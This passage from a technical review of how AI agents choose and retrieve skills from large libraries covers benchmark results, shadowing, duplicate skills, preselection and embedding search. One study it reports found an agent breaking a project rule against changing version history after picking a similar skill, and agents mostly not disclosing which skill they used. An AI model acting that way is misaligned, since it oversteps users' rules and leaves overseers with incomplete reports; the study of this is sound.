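| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26–27 | about 6,400–6,500 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55–56 | none up to 50,000 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 194–195 | none up to 50,000 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro degraded at 45–46 distractors and collapsed at about 35,000. These breakpoints are probably less exact than they look, because many of the rates reported for the largest libraries are multiples of 10%, which suggests few test cases. The differences between models are still large, so the choice of model matters even when the library stays the same.

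F1 declined over a very wide range of library sizes, which is further evidence against a sudden threshold. GPT-5.5's F1 had fallen by at least 0.10 with 56 distractors, but was still 0.33 with 50,000. Opus 4.7 scored 0.46 with 50,000, although it found none of the right skills in 40% of cases. These scores are too low for dependable use.

*SkillCoach* also confirms the effect of similarity with real skills. With the number of distractors held at 50, replacing unrelated skills with very similar ones lowered F1 by 0.16 for Opus 4.7, 0.25 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When no skill applied, most models declined to use one even with similar candidates in the list, so the main difficulty was picking all the applicable skills and no others when some did apply.

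A test with longer lists of unrelated skills gave better results than the January curve would suggest. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, took 82 tasks, each with a known set of relevant skills, and added real skills from a marketplace as distractors. Three open-weight models read the whole list of descriptions and chose up to five skills, without carrying out the task. On average, they chose 98.4% of the relevant skills with no distractors, 91.5% with 10, 88.7% with 100 and 73.9% with 1,000. With 1,000 distractors, the models' averages ranged from 58.4% for MiniMax M2.5 to 82.5% for GLM-5.

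GPT-4o's 20% at 200 skills is therefore weak evidence of what current models can do with distinct skills. Liu and colleagues ensured that no distractor duplicated a relevant skill, so their models rarely had to choose between near-synonyms. Five choices also left room for a mistake or two, since a task needed about 2.5 skills on average.

These averages also don't follow a logarithmic law closely. They fell 2.8 points from 10 to 100 distractors and 14.8 points from 100 to 1,000, whereas a logarithmic law would predict roughly equal losses. Averaging over three models may hide some of the pattern, and four library sizes are too few to establish another formula. *Skill-Use* (2026) found a different pattern in agent runs with 1 to 30 skills, with most of the loss occurring by ten skills and little change afterwards.

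A model that can pick the right skill from a long list may still fail to do so during a task. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the three models loaded only 27.4% of the relevant skills when they also had to carry out the tasks, with the same 1,000 distractors in the list.

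## What agents do when the right skill is one of many

An agent that chooses the wrong skill on a selection test might still complete the task in practice, because it may notice that the skill's instructions don't fit and open another skill or work without one. Researchers therefore have to run whole tasks, changing only the library, to measure how a large library affects finished work.

Song and Wei tested an agent on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 88 tasks in fields such as finance, document processing and scientific computing. Each task comes with one to seven skills chosen by its author, and a run counts as a success only if the result passes every automatic test. The agent first had only the task's own skills, then libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. The largest library combines the skills of all 88 tasks, with exact duplicates removed.

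The experiment used two Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Sonnet 4.6. Song and Wei kept a task for a model only if each of the task's skills raised that model's pass rate by at least four percentage points, so that there was a benefit a larger library could reduce. This left 38 task-model pairs (21 for Haiku, 17 for Sonnet) and 2,545 runs.

Compared with the library of only helpful skills, the pass rate fell by 8 percentage points with 52 skills (95% confidence interval 2 to 15), 14 with 102 (9 to 19) and 21 with 202 (15 to 27). With 202 skills, it fell from just under a half to just over a quarter.

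The average loss across ordinary tasks is probably smaller, since many tasks gain little from their skills. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills, calls the result "a conditional case study" for this reason. Zhang also points out that Song and Wei don't state whether they used separate runs to select the pairs and to measure the loss. If they used the same runs, some pairs may have qualified by luck, which would exaggerate the loss.

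### Shadowing and context overhead

A larger skill library can lower the pass rate in two ways. Shadowing is the loss when distractors lead the agent to pick a wrong skill, or none, even though the right one is installed. Context overhead is the loss when the agent makes the same choice as before but works less well with a longer skill list in its context.

Song and Wei illustrate shadowing with mario-coin-counting, a task about counting coins in a video game. The skills that help are ffmpeg (a video tool), image_editing and object_counter. The full library also contains video-frame-extraction, which belongs to other tasks but has a description that superficially matches the request better. According to the paper's introduction, the agent called this wrong skill in all 26 runs. However, an appendix gives 51 runs for the same example, and the five examples listed there add up to more wrong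 calls than the paper's overall shares allow. The case is therefore more useful as an illustration than as a measure of how often shadowing happens.

To separate the two effects, Song and Wei sorted the runs by the skills the agent called. Let H be the share of runs that called only helpful skills, Z the share that called none, and W the share that called at least one distractor. The lower-case letters h, z and w are the pass rates in these groups, and a subscript 0 marks the library of only helpful skills, where W₀ is zero. The pass rate is H₀h₀ + Z₀z₀ with that library and Hh + Zz + Ww with the full one. The difference between them splits exactly into two parts:

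context overhead = H₀(h₀ − h) + Z₀(z₀ − z)

shadowing = (H₀ − H)h + (Z₀ − Z)z − Ww

The first formula holds the agent's choices fixed and changes only the pass rates. The second uses the pass rates of the full library and changes only the choices. The pooled figures for both models are as follows:

| Skills called | Share, helpful skills only | Pass rate | Share, 202 skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
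| Only helpful ones | H₀ = 0.880 | h₀ = 0.52 | H = 0.526 | h = 0.45 |
| None | Z₀ = 0.120 | z₀ = 0.12 | Z = 0.385 | z = 0.07 |
| At least one distractor | 0 | – | W = 0.089 | w ≈ 0.09 |

Context overhead is 0.88 × 0.07 + 0.12 × 0.05, or about 0.07. Shadowing is 0.354 × 0.45 − 0.265 × 0.07 − 0.089 × 0.09, or about 0.13. Song and Wei report 0.07 and 0.14, and rounding can account for the difference. By this calculation, shadowing causes about two-thirds of the loss.

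About three-quarters of the shadowing loss comes from agents that stopped calling skills, and the rest comes from agents that called a distractor. To separate the two, the shadowing formula can be rearranged as (Z − Z₀)(h − z) + W(h − w). The first term covers the additional runs that called no skill and comes to 0.265 × 0.38, or 0.10. The second covers the runs that called a distractor and comes to 0.03. Runs without a skill often still got part of the way, passing 44% of the individual tests on average, compared with 80% for runs that called only helpful skills.

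### How certain the split is

Song and Wei conclude that failed selection is the main bottleneck and that context overhead is small. Their data at 202 skills support a shadowing effect, with a 95% interval of 6 to 26 points. But they don't show that context overhead is small, because its interval runs from −13 to 25 points and includes values larger than the whole measured loss.

Song and Wei also derive an upper bound on context overhead. They estimate it at 7 points, but the interval reaches 34 points, so it doesn't rule out a large overhead. The bound also assumes that a larger library never raises the pass rate within a group. In the pooled data, however, runs without a skill passed 12% of the time with the smallest library and 27% with 52 skills.

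The results for each model give a different picture from the pooled ones:

| At 202 skills | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, in points | 26 | 15 |
| Context overhead (95% interval) | 9 (−18 to 36) | 11 (−16 to 40) |
| Shadowing (95% interval) | 17 (2 to 37) | 4 (−4 to 15) |
| Runs with only helpful skills, before and after | 81% → 29% | 98% → 81% |
| Runs with no skill, before and after | 19% → 66% | 3% → 5% |
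| Runs with a distractor, before and after | 0% → 5% | 0% → 14% |

For Sonnet, context overhead has the larger point estimate, though neither effect is clearly different from zero. Sonnet's total loss is also uncertain, with an interval of 6 to 24 points in one of the paper's analyses and −11 to 41 in another.

Pooling the two models' runs also makes context overhead look smaller. In runs that called only helpful skills, the pass rate fell by 9 points for Haiku and 11 for Sonnet, but the pooled rate fell by 7. Haiku had largely stopped calling skills by then, so most of these runs came from Sonnet, which passes more often. Averaging the two models' separate estimates gives about 10 points of context overhead and 11 of shadowing.

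Another difficulty is that the agent decides which group a run falls into. If it tends to skip skills on tasks it finds hard, those runs would have passed less often than the others even with the right skill. Zhang makes the same objection to any comparison between runs that retrieved a skill and runs that didn't.

### Skipping skills and picking wrong ones

Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped calling skills, while Sonnet 4.6 kept calling them but increasingly chose wrong ones. Haiku passed only 3% of the runs in which it called no skill, and Sonnet passed about 13% of the runs in which it chose a wrong one. When Sonnet called no skill, it usually didn't need one; with the largest library, it passed 8 of 10 such runs.

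*Skill-Use* tested newer models and also found that the main failure was not opening any skill. The benchmark pairs 79 real skills with 177 tasks and records whether the agent opens the right one. To test the effect of library size, it ran the agent in Claude Code with 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, all but one of them random distractors. The models mostly opened the right skill when it was the only one. They opened it less often as the library grew, though the decline levelled off at ten skills, and weaker models declined the most. In nearly all the failures, the agent called no skill. Wrong calls stayed below a few percent and mostly went to skills with broad descriptions, such as test-driven-development and software-architecture.

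*Skill-Use* interprets the early loss as a fixed drop that occurs whenever an agent has to choose between skills. That fits the results for libraries of up to 30 skills, but Song and Wei found further losses between 52 and 202 skills. Their distractors were also less random, because they came from the same benchmark and some covered related work.

The program that runs a model also affects how often the model opens a skill. In the main test of *Skill-Use*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 each opened the right skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code, but in 65% and 71% in Codex. GPT-5.5 did so in 97% of runs in both. When the researchers put the full skill into the initial instructions, the weaker models used it much more often. In runs where a model used the skill both when it had to open it and when it was given the full text, it followed the instructions about equally well, so the main problem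 was that models didn't open the skill.

Pushing models to call more skills, however, can also lead them to call skills they don't need. *Skill-Use* included 53 tasks that were related to a skill's topic but didn't require the skill. Among the six models tested, those that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to be worse at avoiding unnecessary skills on these 53.

Opening the right skill also doesn't guarantee that it helps. The benchmark scores how well a run carried out the skill's required steps and avoided its forbidden ones, with 70% of the weight on the required steps. The researchers compared 779 runs that opened the right skill with runs on the same tasks without a library. Runs that opened the skill but scored below about 0.5 completed less of the task than runs without a library, perhaps because the agent committed to a procedure and didn't finish it.

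Adding descriptions can also hurt performance when the list is quite short. On a benchmark of medical calculations, *SkillBrowser* (2026) varied only the number of descriptions the model saw, keeping the tasks and the needed skill fixed. When the number rose from 4 to 32, the share of tasks in which the small model Qwen3-8B loaded the needed skill fell from 76.1% to 48.7%, and its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.6%.

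### Two skills for the same job

Duplicates pose a different problem, because an agent can complete the task with either skill and still ignore what the user wanted. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *One Skill Too Many* that 23.5% of skills installed in public projects do the same job as another skill in the same project. They tested 312 pairs of such skills in Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. Each request was for a job that one installed skill does, and the researchers then added either its near-equivalent or an unrelated skill.

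With only the right skill installed, the agent ignored it in 30.3% of runs. Adding the unrelated skill lowered use of the right one by 5.9 percentage points, and adding the near-equivalent lowered it by 19.9. The agent used neither skill in 36.0% of runs with the unrelated skill and 38.0% with the near-equivalent, so even one irrelevant addition made skipping somewhat more common, which agrees with the early losses in *Skill-Use*. Only the similar skill tended to replace the right one, with the agent using the near-equivalent alone in 12.1% of runs and the unrelated skill alone in 0.1%.

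An ordinary benchmark would have missed the conflict because the task completion rate didn't fall. But the agent met requirements found only in the installed skill 5.6 points less often. In one case, a project's skill called checkpoint forbade any change to the project's version history. After the researchers added a similar skill, Haiku 4.5 used that one and committed the work to the history. In nearly all the runs where one skill replaced the other, including this one, the agent didn't mention in its final reply which skill it had used.

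The models differed, as they did in Song and Wei's experiment. With both similar skills installed, Haiku 4.5 used neither in 56.4% of runs, compared with 15.5% for Opus 5, which often read both. Yan and colleagues had to raise Claude Code's limit on the length of the skill list, because the default limit would have cut at least one of the two descriptions from 95.8% of the lists shown to Opus 5.

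A simple guard largely solved the conflict by blocking the agent's first attempt to open the near-equivalent and directing it to the installed skill. The agent switched in 96% of 179 cases, and across all runs it met 9.1 percentage points more of the requirements found only in the installed skill. However, the guard works only for known duplicates, because someone has to specify which skill takes precedence.

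### Skills that agents recognise but do not load

The three models that Liu and colleagues tested recognised far more skills than they loaded at work. With 1,000 distractors, the gap was widest for GLM-5, which named 82.5% of the relevant skills but loaded only 20.9%. The table shows how loading declined as the library grew, averaged over the three models:

| Irrelevant skills added | Relevant skills loaded | Runs that loaded no skill | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
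|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Loading the wrong skill can't explain the decline, because even with 1,000 distractors the agents loaded an irrelevant skill in only about 7% of runs. In about half of those runs, the irrelevant skill closely resembled a relevant one that the agent had missed, such as pdf-reader in place of pdf.

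Task success fell later and less steeply than skill loading, because capable models can often work out a procedure without the skill. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded 81.3% of the relevant skills with no distractors and 30.9% with 1,000, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. Monitoring only task success could therefore miss a large drop in how often the agent loads relevant skills.

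To find out why agents leave skills unopened, Liu and colleagues ran further tests on ten tasks with 1,000 distractors. With the distractors unaltered, the agents loaded 18.6% of the relevant skills. When the researchers replaced the distractors' names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length, this rose to 63.9%, not far below the 73.5% without distractors. Replacing only the descriptions raised it by about as much. The length of the list therefore explains little of the failure to load skills, although it could still affect how well an agent works afterwards. Placeholders also make the readable skills stand out, so the test can't show exactly how the distractors' descriptions interfere.

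Telling the agents to consider skills before starting helped less, raising loading to 44.6%. In their first replies, the agents planned to use 39.9% of the relevant skills, while the same models found 70.6% when choosing skills was their only task. Sometimes they didn't follow their plans. On a cruise-control task, GLM-5 said it would load three skills, opened only the one for control loops, and failed.

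Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent working on a task treats each skill description ("load this skill when...") as another instruction to keep in mind, which competes with the task. This would explain why agents find it easier to choose a skill when that is all they have to do, but the researchers inferred it from the agents' behaviour and didn't examine the models' internal processing.

Training may help an agent to ignore skills that it doesn't need. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trained a model to call skills selectively, then added skills from unrelated domains, such as fitness tracking, to a list of 18. The model almost never called the added skills. Its success rate was 24.2% with the original 18 skills, 25.4% with 38 and 21.4% with 68. The added skills were easy to dismiss, so the result is weak evidence about libraries with overlapping skills.

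### Choosing before the work starts

If agents choose well only when they do nothing else, a system can make the choice a separate step. Liu and colleagues call this preselection. A selector reads the task and passes at most five skills to the agent, which sees only their descriptions and still has to open the ones it wants. They compared three selectors:

- A language model reads every description and picks up to five skills.
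- An embedding search returns the five skills closest to the task's text.
- A hybrid selector has a language model write several search queries for different parts of the task, pools the results, and then has the model pick from the pool.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents solved in at least one of three runs. At 10,000 skills, Liu and colleagues left out the two methods that require a full list because the list would have been too long.

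| Irrelevant skills added | No preselection | Language model | Embedding search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 54.3 | 52.4 | 48.0 | 53.7 |
| 100 | 49.4 | 54.9 | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 38.6 | 51.6 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| 10,000 | – | – | 41.5 | 50.4 |

Preselection made no useful difference with ten added skills. With 1,000, the hybrid selector raised the success rate by 14 points, to about the level reached without distractors. Each figure comes from 82 tasks and three models, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance, but the gains at 1,000 are unlikely to be. Liu and colleagues recommend preselection once a library reaches around 100 skills. They recommend using a language model as the selector while the full list still fits in its context, and the hybrid method for libraries of thousands.

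Preselection reduced the failure to load skills but didn't eliminate it. With 1,000 distractors, the hybrid selector passed 81.9% of the relevant skills to the agents, and the agents loaded 67.1%. With 10,000 distractors, the selector passed 72.2% and the agents loaded 55.2%.

The main drawback is that the agent can't use a skill the selector left out, even if the need for it becomes clear halfway through the task. With 1,000 distractors, the agent saw on average 1.97 of a task's 2.52 relevant skills after hybrid selection and 1.78 after selection by a language model. Three of the 82 tasks had more than five relevant skills, so a limit of five had to exclude some. Liu and colleagues suggest that future systems could revisit the selection during the task.

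*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents gained much less from skills when they had to retrieve them from large collections of general-purpose ones. Adapting the retrieved skills to the task recovered much of the lost benefit if those skills were reasonably relevant, but it couldn't make up for skills that the library lacked.

Preselection also delays the start of the task. With 1,000 distractors, the median delay was 19 seconds with a language model and 41 seconds with the hybrid method, which calls a model twice. This is short compared with the runs, which averaged about 17 minutes without preselection, but a user waiting for a quick answer would notice it. Either method cut the tokens used per run by about 72%, because the agent no longer has to process the full list at every step.

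## Finding skills by embedding search

A model can't read a list of tens of thousands of skills for every task, so a large library needs a search that first narrows the list. Embedding search is a common choice because it is fast and can match texts with similar meanings even when they share few words. It worked well in Voyager's small library, but in large collections of real skills it often misses ones that a task needs.

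### From a task to a shortlist

An embedding search ranks skills by how close their vectors are to the query's and gives the agent the top k. A skill's vector may represent its description alone or the description followed by the body. The query may be the task text alone, or it may also include a suggested solution, as Voyager's did.

The cutoff depends only on rank, so with k = 5 the search returns five skills even if none fits, and it drops the sixth even if that one is almost as close as the fifth. A minimum similarity removes poor matches but can't bring back the sixth skill. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) used both rules in a test that gave Claude Code at most three skills, each with a similarity of at least 0.30.

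The median skill in their collection has 1,583 tokens, but some of the embedding models they compared process only 512, so a vector meant to cover the body leaves out most of a typical skill.

### Near-duplicates that fill the shortlist

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the sales tables in some PDF reports and chart the monthly totals. The task needs one skill for extracting tables and another for drawing charts. In this invented library, the extraction skill has four near-duplicates:

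| Rank | Skill | Similarity to the task | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | extract-pdf-tables-v2 | 0.82 | extracts tables |
| 2 | pdf-table-reader | 0.81 | extracts tables |
| 3 | extract-pdf-tables | 0.80 | extracts tables |
| 4 | tables-from-pdf | 0.79 | extracts tables |
| 5 | sales-pdf-tables | 0.78 | extracts tables |
| 6 | plot-monthly-totals | 0.60 | draws charts |

With k = 5, the agent retrieves five table-extraction skills and no charting skill. If the needed skills are extract-pdf-tables and plot-monthly-totals, Recall@5 is 1/2. Without the four near-duplicates, plot-monthly-totals would rank second and Recall@5 would be 1, even though the skill's similarity to the task would still be 0.60.

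In general, if c interchangeable skills score above a second skill that the task needs, the search finds the second skill only when k is at least c + 1. Raising k to 6 solves the problem here until someone adds another copy. A better embedding model might not help, because all five extraction skills match the task. Instead, the system could group duplicates before the cutoff, much as hierarchical routing groups similar skills, or the maintainer could merge them.

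Duplicates also distort measurements of search quality, as they do in tests of selection. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare closely matching skills in their test set, then treated interchangeable ones as the same answer. This raised scores by an average of 3.3 points on NDCG@10, a ranking measure out of 100 that gives more credit to correct skills near the top. The order of the 19 search methods didn't change.

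### Matching the topic but not the need

A skill can also rank highly because it covers the same topic as the task, even if it can't do the job. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, give the example of a task that requires transcribing recordings on the user's own computer. A cloud transcription service and a skill for synchronising subtitles with video both look relevant, but neither can do this.

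One experiment tested how embedding search handles skills that resemble the right ones in topic but have a different function. It used 75 tasks from SkillsBench and added 780 invented skills of this kind to a pool of 78,361. Although the additions made up only 1% of the pool, each of the seven embedding models in the main comparison ranked a needed skill first on two to four fewer tasks.

The opposite problem arises when the task doesn't name the procedure it needs. A logic puzzle about rain and umbrellas may require modus tollens (if A implies B and B is false, then A is false), but the puzzle mentions only the weather. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, Su, Long and colleagues (2026) tested search on 5,400 questions with a library of 26,262 skills, including 636 they had prepared for these questions. The embedding model BGE ranked the right skill in its top ten results for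 86.1% of questions about applying theorems, but for only 20.5% of questions about logical reasoning patterns. BM25, which matches words and gives rare ones more weight, did so for 80.7% and 36.1%, respectively.

Long requests are also harder to match to skills, because most of their text is background. In *SkillRet*, the median test request has 170 words, but much of the useful signal came from a single sentence. Masking the sentence in each request that contributed most to the match with the right skill lowered an untrained embedding model's NDCG@10 from 73.4 to 56.3.

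### Requests that need several skills

One vector has to represent the whole request, even if the request has several parts. It may then lie between the vectors of the needed skills without being especially close to any of them. Kang and colleagues measured how often all the needed skills appeared in the first ten results, using Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with and without training on skill search:

| Skills needed | Without skill-search training | With skill-search training |
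|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 42.1% |

If the untrained model found each skill independently 83.8% of the time, it would find both skills for 70% of two-skill requests and all three for 59% of three-skill requests. The measured rates are much lower, so having more skills to find explains only part of the decline. Requests for several skills may also be harder in other ways, but the large improvement from training suggests that the combined query is a major part of the problem.

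The skills in the shortlist also have to be useful together. In *Skill Is Not Document*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether sets of closely related skills could all serve one natural request. The model accepted 56.3% of pairs and 36.5% of triples. It rejected the pair "Code Review" and "Systematic Code Review", for example, because one of them would be enough. A search that scores each skill separately can't assess whether skills are useful together.

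### Searching 34,198 real skills

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* tested search on a collection of 34,198 public skills, using tasks from SkillsBench. The researchers added the skills that the benchmark's creators had written for those tasks to the collection. They counted only these added skills as correct, so retrieving an equally useful public skill counted as an error.

| Search method | Recall@3 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
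|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding search with the task's text | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Repeated keyword search | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Repeated embedding search | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Repeated search with both, descriptions only | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Repeated search with both, descriptions and bodies | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

In the repeated searches, Claude Opus 4.6 divided the task into parts and searched for each one. It could rephrase a query that returned poor results and open a candidate's full text before choosing. Repeated searching accounts for most of the gain from 47.0% to 65.5%, since repeated embedding search alone reached 63.1%. Separate queries help when a task needs several skills, and the model can search for a procedure by name even if the task never mentions it. The best method's first ten results still missed about a third of the tailored skills.

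The combined search merges the keyword and embedding rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses a skill's position in each list and ignores its raw scores. With equal weights, the formula is:

score = 1/(60 + rank in list 1) + 1/(60 + rank in list 2)

A skill ranked third on both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.0317. A skill ranked first on one list and tenth on the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307. The method therefore slightly favours skills that do well in both searches.

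The researchers then ran three models on 84 tasks to see how search affected the finished work. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed:

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Tailored skills, with the agent choosing what to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Five search results, with tailored skills in the collection | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
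| Five search results, without tailored skills in the collection | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's pass rate fell by 17 points between the first and fourth rows, but most of that loss occurred before Claude had to search for skills. The rate fell 4.2 points when Claude could choose which skills to load, and another 7.7, to 43.5%, when distractors brought the list to five skills. It fell 3.4 more when Claude had to search for the tailored skills, and the last 1.7 when those skills were removed from the collection. Better search could therefore recover only a small part of Claude's loss unless it also helped Claude choose which of the retrieved skills to load.

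The two weaker models lost more when the tailored skills were no longer available, and both did worse than with no skills at all. The researchers suggest that these models spent effort following unhelpful instructions that Claude could ignore. Each percentage comes from 252 runs, so the one-to-three-point differences between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the evidence that the skills gave no clear benefit is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

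The first row also sets a very high standard. In one task, the agent must identify flood days at river-monitoring stations, and its three tailored skills name the data service and provide the web address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting the days. A general-purpose library would rarely contain such a complete guide to one task.

### From 200 to 100,000 skills

*SkillZip* measured the effect of library growth by enlarging the library while keeping the SkillsBench requests fixed. It compared its own search with SkillDAG, which uses a graph of relations between skills and so isn't plain embedding search. First-hit accuracy is the share of requests for which a correct skill ranks first. Confusion is the rate at which the method returns a similar but wrong skill.

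| Skills in library | SkillDAG, first-hit accuracy | SkillDAG, confusion | SkillZip, first-hit accuracy | SkillZip, confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72.1% | 8.5% | 78.3% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 15.8% | 73.6% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 52.4% | 34.5% | 68.9% | 9.8% |
| 100,000 | 41.8% | 48.2% | 65.1% | 12.4% |

SkillDAG's accuracy fell by 30.3 points as the library grew from 200 to 100,000 skills, or about 3.4 points per doubling. If accuracy and confusion were measured on the same requests, confusion between similar skills caused about 30% of SkillDAG's errors at 200 skills and 83% at 100,000.

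SkillZip tries to solve this by ranking sections of skills. For example, skills for cleaning a CSV file and building a pivot table may both begin by loading a table and checking its headers. A search for whole skills compares all of this shared text. SkillZip gives each section its own vector, so the section that builds the pivot table can match a request for one. The search works as follows:

1. A program divides each skill into sections by role, such as inputs, operations and checks. A language model helps where the boundaries are unclear.
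2. For each request, the system extracts a list of subgoals.
3. It compares each section with a subgoal and with the full request, and keeps the higher of the two similarities.
4. It ranks the skills once by description and once by their best section, then combines the rankings by reciprocal rank fusion.
5. It assembles the best sections, along with the inputs and checks they depend on, into the text that the agent receives.

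The sections seem to account for most of the advantage. When the researchers replaced them with whole skills in the 1,000-skill library, first-hit accuracy fell from 73.6% to 66.7%, the same as SkillDAG's. Using sections also makes the index much larger, with 4.77 million sections for 100,000 skills. Search and assembly took 248 milliseconds per request with 100,000 skills, compared with 18 milliseconds with 200.

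The size of the advantage is less certain, because SkillZip's developers also ran the rival method, and their plain embedding baseline is suspiciously weak. It ranked a correct skill first for only 3.6% of requests in the 1,000-skill library. Using tasks from the same benchmark, Zheng and colleagues measured 58.7% for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B among 78,361 skills, which is also well above SkillDAG's 41.8% among 100,000. The two teams used different skill pools and slightly different sets of tasks, but the gap between their embedding results is too large to ignore. SkillDAG's decline is evidence that a search method can become less accurate as the library grows, though the accuracy of other methods may fall much less.

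### Searching bodies as well as descriptions

An agent usually sees only descriptions when it chooses, but a search system can read the bodies too. In the pool that Zheng and colleagues used, the median description has 21 words and the median body 704. They tested three systems that combine an embedding search with a second model that reorders the results. The table shows first-hit accuracy, averaged over the pools with and without the 780 invented distractors:

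| System | Original descriptions | Descriptions rewritten from the bodies | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small Qwen3 models | 26.7% | 56.7% | 64.0% |
| Two large Qwen3 models | 24.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| SkillRouter, two small models trained for skill search | 27.3% | 52.7% | 74.0% |

Removing the bodies lowered accuracy by 37 to 47 points. For the middle column, GPT-5.4-mini wrote new descriptions from the full skills without seeing the tasks. These recovered much of the loss, so a maintainer who can't index the bodies could still benefit from better descriptions. However, the researchers rewrote only the descriptions of the correct skills, not those of the distractors, and rewriting the whole library might produce a different result.

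Part of the gap also arises because the SkillRouter models had learned from full texts. In a fairer comparison, an embedding model trained on descriptions alone reached 51.3% and one trained and tested on full texts reached 65.3%, so the bodies still added 14 points.

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, by contrast, indexing the bodies raised Recall@5 by only two points. The agent could open skills during its search, so it already had access to the same information. The system also gave the body only 5% of the weight in its similarity score, the setting that worked best in a preliminary test. Indexing bodies probably helps most when the system searches once and no model inspects the candidates.

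### Reranking the first results

An embedding model processes the request and the skill separately, so it can't compare their details. A reranker processes both together and scores the pair. Reranking a whole library is too slow, so the system reranks only a shortlist, typically the first 20 or 50 results.

SkillRouter's trained embedding model had a first-hit accuracy of 65.3% by itself. An off-the-shelf reranker raised this to 70.7%, and one trained for this task raised it to 74.0%. The trained reranker learned to rank the right skill above the other 19 candidates, which were often relevant too. When Zheng and colleagues instead trained it to judge each skill as right or wrong on its own, accuracy dropped to 43.3%.

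Su and colleagues used ordinary language models to rerank the first 50 results from BM25. The benefit varied widely with the kind of question, as these results for Qwen3-32B show:

| Questions | Recall@1, BM25 | Recall@1, after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical calculations | 29.3% | 91.2% |
| Applying theorems | 57.2% | 77.4% |
| Answering questions with tools | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Logical reasoning patterns | 12.0% | 31.4% |
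| Programming with software libraries | 23.6% | 28.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 13.2% | 22.3% |

Many questions in the last two rows need several skills, so Recall@1 can't reach 100% there. For medical calculations, three of the six models tested reached the same Recall@10 of 92.5%. Probably only 92.5% of the correct skills were among the 50 candidates, so no reranker could score higher.

The better ranking also led to more correct answers. Qwen3-32B answered 50.8% of all questions correctly without a skill, 54.3% with BM25's first result and 61.8% with the first result after reranking. It answered 67.2% correctly when given the correct skills directly. Across the six models, BM25's first result produced 20 to 30% of the improvement from the correct skills, and the reranked result produced 61 to 67%.

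Reranking adds less when the first search is already strong. In *SkillRet*, a reranker raised the NDCG@10 of the best embedding model from 86.4 to 87.7. Even when the researchers added every missing correct skill to the shortlist, the score reached only 88.9. The embedding search took 26 milliseconds per request and the reranker took 831, so a system that has to respond quickly might omit the reranker.

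### Training that allows for duplicates

An embedding model learns to find skills from pairs of requests and correct skills, plus wrong skills for contrast. A standard training loss for one request is:

loss = −log(e^(s₀/τ) / (e^(s₀/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …))

Here s₀ is the request's similarity to the correct skill; s₁, s₂ and so on are its similarities to the wrong skills; and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Training lowers the loss by moving the request's vector closer to the correct skill and further from the wrong ones.

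The wrong skills most useful for training are those that resemble the correct one, but in a library with many duplicates, some of them will work just as well as the correct one. If such a duplicate has the same similarity score as the correct skill, the fraction in the formula is at most 1/2, so the loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. To lower it further, the model has to separate the two by details unrelated to their function, such as formatting.

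Zheng and colleagues therefore removed a wrong example if it had the same name as the correct skill, or if the two had a Jaccard text similarity above 0.6 or an embedding similarity above 0.92. This filter removed about 10% of the wrong examples and raised the embedding model's first-hit accuracy from 61.3% to 65.3%. The gain equals three of the 75 tasks, so its size is uncertain.

*SkillRet* has a much larger test set, with 4,392 requests and 6,006 skills that don't appear in its training data:

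| Search method | Recall@10 | All needed skills in first ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 67.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.3% | 54.1% |
| Best model without skill-search training | 76.2% | 61.6% |
| SkillRouter's embedding model | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| SkillRet-Embedding-0.6B | 87.7% | 78.9% |
| SkillRet-Embedding-8B | 93.3% | 88.1% |

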